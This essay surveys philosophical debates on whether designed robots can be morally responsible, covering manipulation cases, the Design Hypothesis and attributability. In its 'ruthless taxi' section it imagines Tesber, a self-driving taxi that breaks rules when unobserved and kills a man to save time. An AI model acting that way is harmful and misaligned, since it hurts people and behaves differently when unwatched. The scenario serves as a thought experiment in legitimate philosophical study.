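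"Partial responsibility" is a loose description of Hanson's position, because he denies that nonhuman things are responsible in their own right. He assigns responsibility to the whole without giving the car a portion of it.

For the second view, Hakli and Mäkelä cite Neuhäuser, who doubts that robots are moral agents but thinks they can belong to responsible groups. They reply that if robots cannot be moral agents, they cannot be partially responsible either.

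The claim is plausible if partial responsibility means a share of the blame. When two burglars wheel a safe out of a house on a trolley, they can share the blame because each is the kind of agent that can be blamed. The trolley gets no blame even though it carries all the weight. A robot that chose the route would contribute more than the trolley, but choosing a route takes only engineering autonomy.

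Partial responsibility might instead mean reduced responsibility, like that of a ten-year-old who knows that stealing is wrong but doesn't fully understand why. In 2016, Hakli and Mäkelä wondered whether moral agency might be a matter of degree. If it is, a robot could be responsible to some extent without being a full moral agent. One answer is that the capacities come in degrees but responsibility begins only above a certain threshold. *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025), which Hakli and Mäkelä co-wrote, describes this as the usual view. The conditional claim then holds for robots below the threshold, though a threshold still has to be justified.

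The claim also leaves open whether a hybrid agent could be responsible as a whole while its robots are not responsible at all, much as Pettit thinks a company can be responsible while its computers are not. Hakli and Mäkelä argue against this possibility too. The 2007 argument would not be enough on its own to rule it out, because it assumed that a group acts only through the intentional actions of its human members, whereas a hybrid agent might also act through a robot that no human is controlling at the time.

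*Bad Arguments for Responsibility Sharing*, an earlier conference paper (2018), rejects three arguments for shared responsibility as invalid. One is based on properties that come in degrees, another on responsibility gaps and the third on extended agency.

Hybrid agents differ from people who use AI as part of their own thinking. Telakivi and colleagues imagine Mari, whose borderline personality disorder is so severe that she cannot make free choices. Smart clothing improves her impulse control, so she can make moral decisions about how she handles her emotions. Because the clothing isn't autonomous, Mari is a single agent using a device rather than half of a pair of agents, but the device can determine whether she is a moral agent in this area. Like a patient whose surgeons restore her ability to reason, Mari becomes more responsible through a capacity that other people engineered.

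## Can a designed agent be responsible after all?

By 2019 Hakli and Mäkelä were arguing that no product of engineering could be morally responsible. In his University of Leeds doctoral thesis, *Artificial Moral Agency* (2023), the philosopher Zacharus Gudmunsen finds in both of their papers the claim that designing an agent always makes it fail the conditions for autonomy that responsibility requires. He calls this claim the Design Hypothesis. He thinks it is false, though he believes that nearly all actual ways of designing an agent do remove its autonomy.

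The Design Hypothesis is broader than the 2016 argument, which depended on a goal the robot could not shed. Hakli and Mäkelä's less cautious sentences suggest Gudmunsen's reading, but someone could reject the Design Hypothesis and still accept the claim about unsheddable goals.

Gudmunsen uses "design" to mean intentionally creating or modifying physical material to give the result a function, where that function must explain a good deal of what the thing does. A geneticist who edits one gene to make a child resistant to cancer has not designed the child in this sense, because cancer resistance explains little of how the child will behave. Dogs are a borderline case, since people have bred them for particular kinds of behaviour. Robots are clearly designed. Evolution doesn't design anyone, because it has no intentions.

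### The zygote case

Philosophers of free will have their own thought experiments, called design cases, about agents whom somebody deliberately created to have certain values or do certain things. Mele's zygote case is among the most discussed. In it, a goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. Her universe is deterministic, meaning that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, and she knows enough about both to predict the future. She assembles a zygote in a woman, Mary, knowing that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will deliberate rationally, judge a certain act best, and bring about the event by doing it. In an extended version, Diana plans everything Ernie ever does.

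Ernie is more like a robot than Beth is, because Diana didn't have to erase any existing values, as Beth's brainwashers did. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* compares Ernie with Bernie, who is exactly like him except that his zygote formed in the ordinary way. Many people feel that Ernie is less responsible than Bernie. On some theories, manipulation excuses people when it gives them attitudes by bypassing their own reasoning. These theories can't explain the feeling about Ernie, because nobody changed his attitudes in that way.

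Engineers cannot foresee the future as Diana can. A case by Derk Pereboom, which Gudmunsen also discusses, is closer to their situation. Neuroscientists program a man called Plum at the beginning of his life so that his reasoning is often selfish. Plum can generally regulate his behaviour by moral reasons, and no irresistible desire drives him. But in the circumstances he faces, his selfish reasoning leads him to kill someone, as the neuroscientists intended. Pereboom thinks that Plum is not responsible, and that it makes no difference whether the programming happened seconds or forty years before the killing. If he is right, a robot's programming could undermine its responsibility long after the engineers stopped controlling it, which is the result Hakli and Mäkelä need.

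### The "no difference" reply

Hakli and Mäkelä are compatibilists, so they think people could be responsible even in a deterministic universe. Many compatibilists would say Ernie is responsible. Bernie didn't choose his genes or his surroundings any more than Ernie did. Both men reason well and do what they judge best, so if Ernie is not responsible, it is hard to see how Bernie could be. Behdadi and Munthe, whom Gudmunsen quotes, argue similarly that a condition that excludes machines for being designed will fail to distinguish them from humans.

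Harry Frankfurt and Gary Watson can give this reply about Beth as well as Ernie, since they think an agent's history is irrelevant. John Martin Fischer thinks history matters but still holds Ernie responsible. In his view, if neuroscientists interfere with Plum's brain when he is an adult, the reasoning that leads to the killing is not his own. But if they set up his way of reasoning at the start of his life, it can be his, because he has never had another. Mele, too, wrote that compatibilists should see Ernie as free and responsible.

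This is awkward for Hakli and Mäkelä, who took their account of autonomy from Mele. Gudmunsen thinks their answer to the objection fails to address it. They say that only some kinds of determination threaten autonomy, but Frankfurt and Fischer are compatibilists too and can agree. Hakli and Mäkelä have to explain why engineering is one of the threatening kinds.

Gudmunsen concludes too quickly that Mele cannot help Hakli and Mäkelä here. Ernie grows up in the usual way, and nothing in the story prevents him from shedding his values, but the devil's creature in Mele's 1995 book comes into existence with attitudes it cannot shed. One can consistently hold Ernie responsible and excuse the creature, and Hakli and Mäkelä can say that robots resemble the creature. They would then have to defend the difficult claim that robots cannot shed their goals, but they would not have to show that Ernie is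 less responsible than Bernie.

### Does it matter that another agent is involved?

Other philosophers look for the difference between Ernie and Bernie in Diana. According to *Manipulation cases in free will and moral responsibility, part 2*, Herdova proposes that Ernie is Diana's tool, and that being someone's tool can reduce or even eliminate responsibility. Signs that you are someone's tool include that they covertly ensured, without your consent, that you would act in a certain way, and that they have a stake in your doing so. Most robots would show several of these signs, though their makers need not hide anything. But a person can be a tool and still be to blame. For example, a spy whose handlers lied to him about which country he serves is their tool, but he is still responsible if he blackmails a clerk.

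Fischer doubts that a creator's intentions matter. *Mele's Digital Zygote*, which applies the case to the developers of neural networks, recounts his three variations. A couple conceives Ernie by accident, because they want a child, or because they want to cause a particular act thirty years later. Fischer holds that even in the third variation the parents aren't responsible for what Ernie does, and he concludes that Diana isn't either. *Mele's Digital Zygote* replies that the parents aren't responsible because they can't foresee the act, whereas Diana can. This is a good reply about creators, and it matters for companies that can predict what their products will do. But it doesn't settle whether Ernie is responsible, because he and Diana could both be to blame, like a hired killer and his client.

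Gudmunsen agrees with Fischer that the creator's intentions are beside the point, but he thinks that what the creator does can still matter. He adapts a test from Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias, who look for an action's causal source, which is the earlier factor with the strongest and most dependable causal connection to it. Suppose a woman decides to go home after work, and does. If she had decided to stay out, she would have, whatever the weather and whether or not a friend had called. Her decision is therefore the causal source. But if a kidnapper had been waiting to take her home whatever she decided, his plan would have had a more dependable connection to where she ended up than her decision did.

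Designers often have this kind of connection with what their products do. In Gudmunsen's example, someone designing a golf ball for use on the moon would choose a heavier material to make up for the weaker gravity, so that the ball would still do what she wants.

Hannah Tierney and David Glick pointed out a flaw in this test. Suppose a driver who isn't paying attention hits a pothole and crashes. The test might identify the pothole as the causal source, but the driver is still to blame. Gudmunsen therefore restricts the test to agents, so you are not responsible for an action if *another agent's* action is its causal source.

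Ordinary people usually pass this version of the test. Deciding to have a child does not reliably produce any particular set of genes, so parents are not the causal source of what their child inherits. Upbringing may be the causal source of some habits and tastes, but not of most of what an adult does. Someone indoctrinated by a cult from birth might fail the test for so many actions that she is not responsible in general.

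The restriction to agents creates a problem. Mele imagined Beth getting her new values by passing through an electrical field instead of from brainwashers, and he thought she would lose her autonomy either way. Gudmunsen has to say that the field leaves her autonomous, and he accepts this. He compares her to someone born in Nazi Germany, whose bad luck does not remove her responsibility. But that person grew into her values over many years, whereas Beth would instantly lose values she had spent years thinking through. If she later learned that the dean had built the field, she could reasonably be angry with him, but it is hard to believe that her devotion to work had been her own until then.

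### Evolved robots

Gudmunsen concludes that design usually undermines autonomy. He applies this to every existing designed system and to those that conventional machine learning produces. He probably includes programs that engineers "evolve" by selecting the best of many variants, because the engineers' choices are still the most reliably connected to the result.

Gudmunsen also rejects two ways around the problem. The first is to pick a robot's desires at random, as Musiał suggests. But if a designer wrote the list of possible desires, the designer may still be the causal source of what the robot does, and if the desires themselves were randomly generated, the result would probably not be a coherent agent. The second is to design a robot to be autonomous. He objects that the designer would still have to choose the robot's brain, eyes and other parts, which would limit what it could do.

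His own test doesn't clearly support this second objection. An engineer's decision to give a robot legs instead of wings explains why it walks to the bank, but not why it robs the bank. If, across many circumstances, the robot would have gone home had it judged robbery to be wrong, its own reasoning seems to be the causal source of the robbery, just as a human robber's would be. Whether a designer is the source of a robot's actions therefore seems to depend on how closely those actions follow the designer's purposes, which could vary widely from robot to robot.

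Gudmunsen thinks the most promising approach is to let robots evolve, so that evolutionary forces, or the robots themselves, become the causal sources of what they do. He thinks evolution protects people in a similar way, because a manipulator has to overcome human drives that no agent put there. Most artificial agents have no such drives to hinder a designer.

Hakli and Mäkelä wrote before this proposal was made, but their 2016 paper implies a reply. They hold that an attitude can be compelled even if no agent caused the compulsion. It follows that an evolved robot with a goal it cannot shed is no better a candidate for responsibility than an engineered one. They do not draw this inference themselves, though they do mention that the most sophisticated robot imaginable might come from an artificial evolutionary process.

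The reply works against evolved robots, but it brings back the problem of the unsheddable drives that evolution gave people. It also implies that a robot lacks responsibility because it cannot shed its goal, wherever the goal came from, rather than because it was engineered. An engineer might then solve the problem by building a robot that can shed its goal.

Gudmunsen has since argued that designed agents can be responsible on every mainstream theory of responsibility, although some theories make designing them much harder than others. The replies to Ernie's case suggest why the difficulty would vary:

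| View | Is Ernie responsible? | What a designer would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| History is irrelevant (Frankfurt, Watson) | Yes | Give the robot the right capacities and relations among its attitudes |
| History matters, but an agent's original design can be its own (Fischer) | Yes | Do the same, and avoid overriding the robot's reasoning later |
| Another agent must not be the causal source (Gudmunsen's thesis) | No, if Diana's act is the source of what he does | Let evolution or chance shape the robot's motives |
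| Responsibility requires that determinism be false (incompatibilists) | No, and neither is Bernie | Build a robot whose choices the past does not settle |

Frankfurt's view is the easiest for a designer to satisfy, but building the capacities could still be very hard. Fischer's view would restrict what engineers do after the robot is finished. A company that replaced a reflective robot's values in an overnight software update would be doing to it roughly what the dean did to Beth.

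### A ruthless taxi

All of these views concern what control an agent needs over its actions or values. Altehenger and colleagues argue that one familiar kind of blame does not require an agent to have had any control over how it became the way it is.

Suppose two people step on your foot, one because somebody pushed her and the other because she wants to hurt you. Both hurt you equally, but only the second has shown you something about herself. It is fitting to think she is cruel and to disapprove of what she did. Philosophers call this responsibility in the attributability sense. An action is attributable to an agent when it expresses what the agent cares about or fails to care about. This differs from deserving harmful blame in the basic sense, which is deserving to suffer blame simply because of what one did, whether or not any good would come of it. You can judge someone cruel without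 thinking that anyone should make her suffer.

Altehenger and colleagues imagine Tesber, a self-driving taxi whose main goal on the road is to maximise profit. Tesber has learned that obeying traffic rules is usually profitable, but that breaking them can be more profitable when nobody is watching. One night, while its passengers are deep in conversation, it detects a man lying in a narrow lane ahead. It cannot drive around him, and stopping or turning back would take time. Tesber calculates that nobody will know and runs him over. If a human driver did this for the same reason, we would call the driver ruthless, and Altehenger and colleagues argue that we should say the same of Tesber.

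They base this on a theory by Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, on which an agent is blameworthy for an action if we can explain the action by the agent's desire for something bad or its lack of a desire for something good. The desires must be intrinsic, meaning that the agent wants the thing for its own sake. To show that Tesber could have such desires, Altehenger and colleagues go through the main theories of desire. On one theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever you believe will bring it about. On another, a desire is a state whose function is to cause such actions. Arpaly and Schroeder's own theory ties desire to learning. You intrinsically desire something if representing it makes your brain, or your program, more likely to release a signal that reinforces what you just did. Tesber could qualify on all of these theories, and serious doubt remains only on a theory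 that identifies desires with dispositions to have feelings.

Hakli and Mäkelä agree that a robot's reward function can count as a pro-attitude, but they see an installed reward function as a reason to doubt that the robot is responsible. Altehenger and colleagues think such a function helps to show that the robot cares about something and is therefore open to blame.

They also need to show that Tesber's *lack* of a desire not to kill explains what it did. Crops may fail because no rain came, but not because aliens neglected to give every creature on Earth eternal life, even though that would have saved the crops, because only the rain could easily have come. Tesber's programmers could easily have given it a desire not to kill, whereas a dog or a toddler could not easily have had such a sophisticated desire. This is meant to explain why we don't blame dogs and toddlers. But it makes Tesber's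 blameworthiness depend partly on what its programmers could easily have built, which is strange if disapproval is fitting because of the ruthlessness Tesber actually has.

Altehenger and colleagues present Hakli and Mäkelä with a dilemma. If the manipulation argument is about who deserves harmful blame, it does not conflict with the view of Altehenger and colleagues, who do not claim that Tesber deserves any. If it is about attributability, it is implausible. A driver might be ruthless because he had a terrible childhood, or because evil neuroscientists made him so. Either cause might make it unfair to punish him, but he would still be ruthless, and running the man over would still show it.

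Hakli and Mäkelä could try to resist the second half of the dilemma. If the dean had made Beth cruel overnight, her old friends might say the cruelty was not really hers, even as they hid from her. But they could say this because they remembered her earlier character. Tesber has no earlier character, so it is harder to say that its ruthlessness belongs to someone else.

The first half is compatible with much of Hakli and Mäkelä's position. Mäkelä argued that holding groups responsible would be *unfair*, and fairness matters most when blame does some harm. If Hakli and Mäkelä mean that a robot could not deserve resentment or punishment for acting on goals its makers gave it, Tesber's case does not refute them. But they would have to give up the broader claim that robots cannot be responsible in any sense.

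### Following rules and feeling pain

Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, bases responsibility on behaviour instead of desires. People can't see one another's motives directly, so they mostly praise and blame what they can observe. Praise and blame train people to follow moral rules, because one feels good and the other hurts, and this works whether or not people understand the reasons for the rules. According to Gogoshin, these practices require only the ability to follow moral norms reliably. A robot with that ability would be responsible even though it was not autonomous. Its programming would be no obstacle, because people in effect program their children too.

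This seems to underrate how much motives matter, since we stop blaming the person who stepped on our foot once we learn that somebody pushed her. It also leads to a different verdict on Tesber. Gogoshin holds that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the ability that responsibility requires. A taxi that breaks them whenever nobody is looking would presumably lack it too, so only the well-behaved robot would be responsible.

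Carissa Véliz argues in *Moral zombies* (2021) that algorithms are not moral agents because they do not feel anything. She holds that understanding what it means to hurt someone requires having felt pain, and that a being without feelings cannot value anything or act for moral reasons. Her objection is not that algorithms are designed, and Gudmunsen lists her among the writers who reject that objection. Her argument would rule out an evolved robot that felt nothing, but not the conscious, feeling robot that Hakli and Mäkelä imagine.
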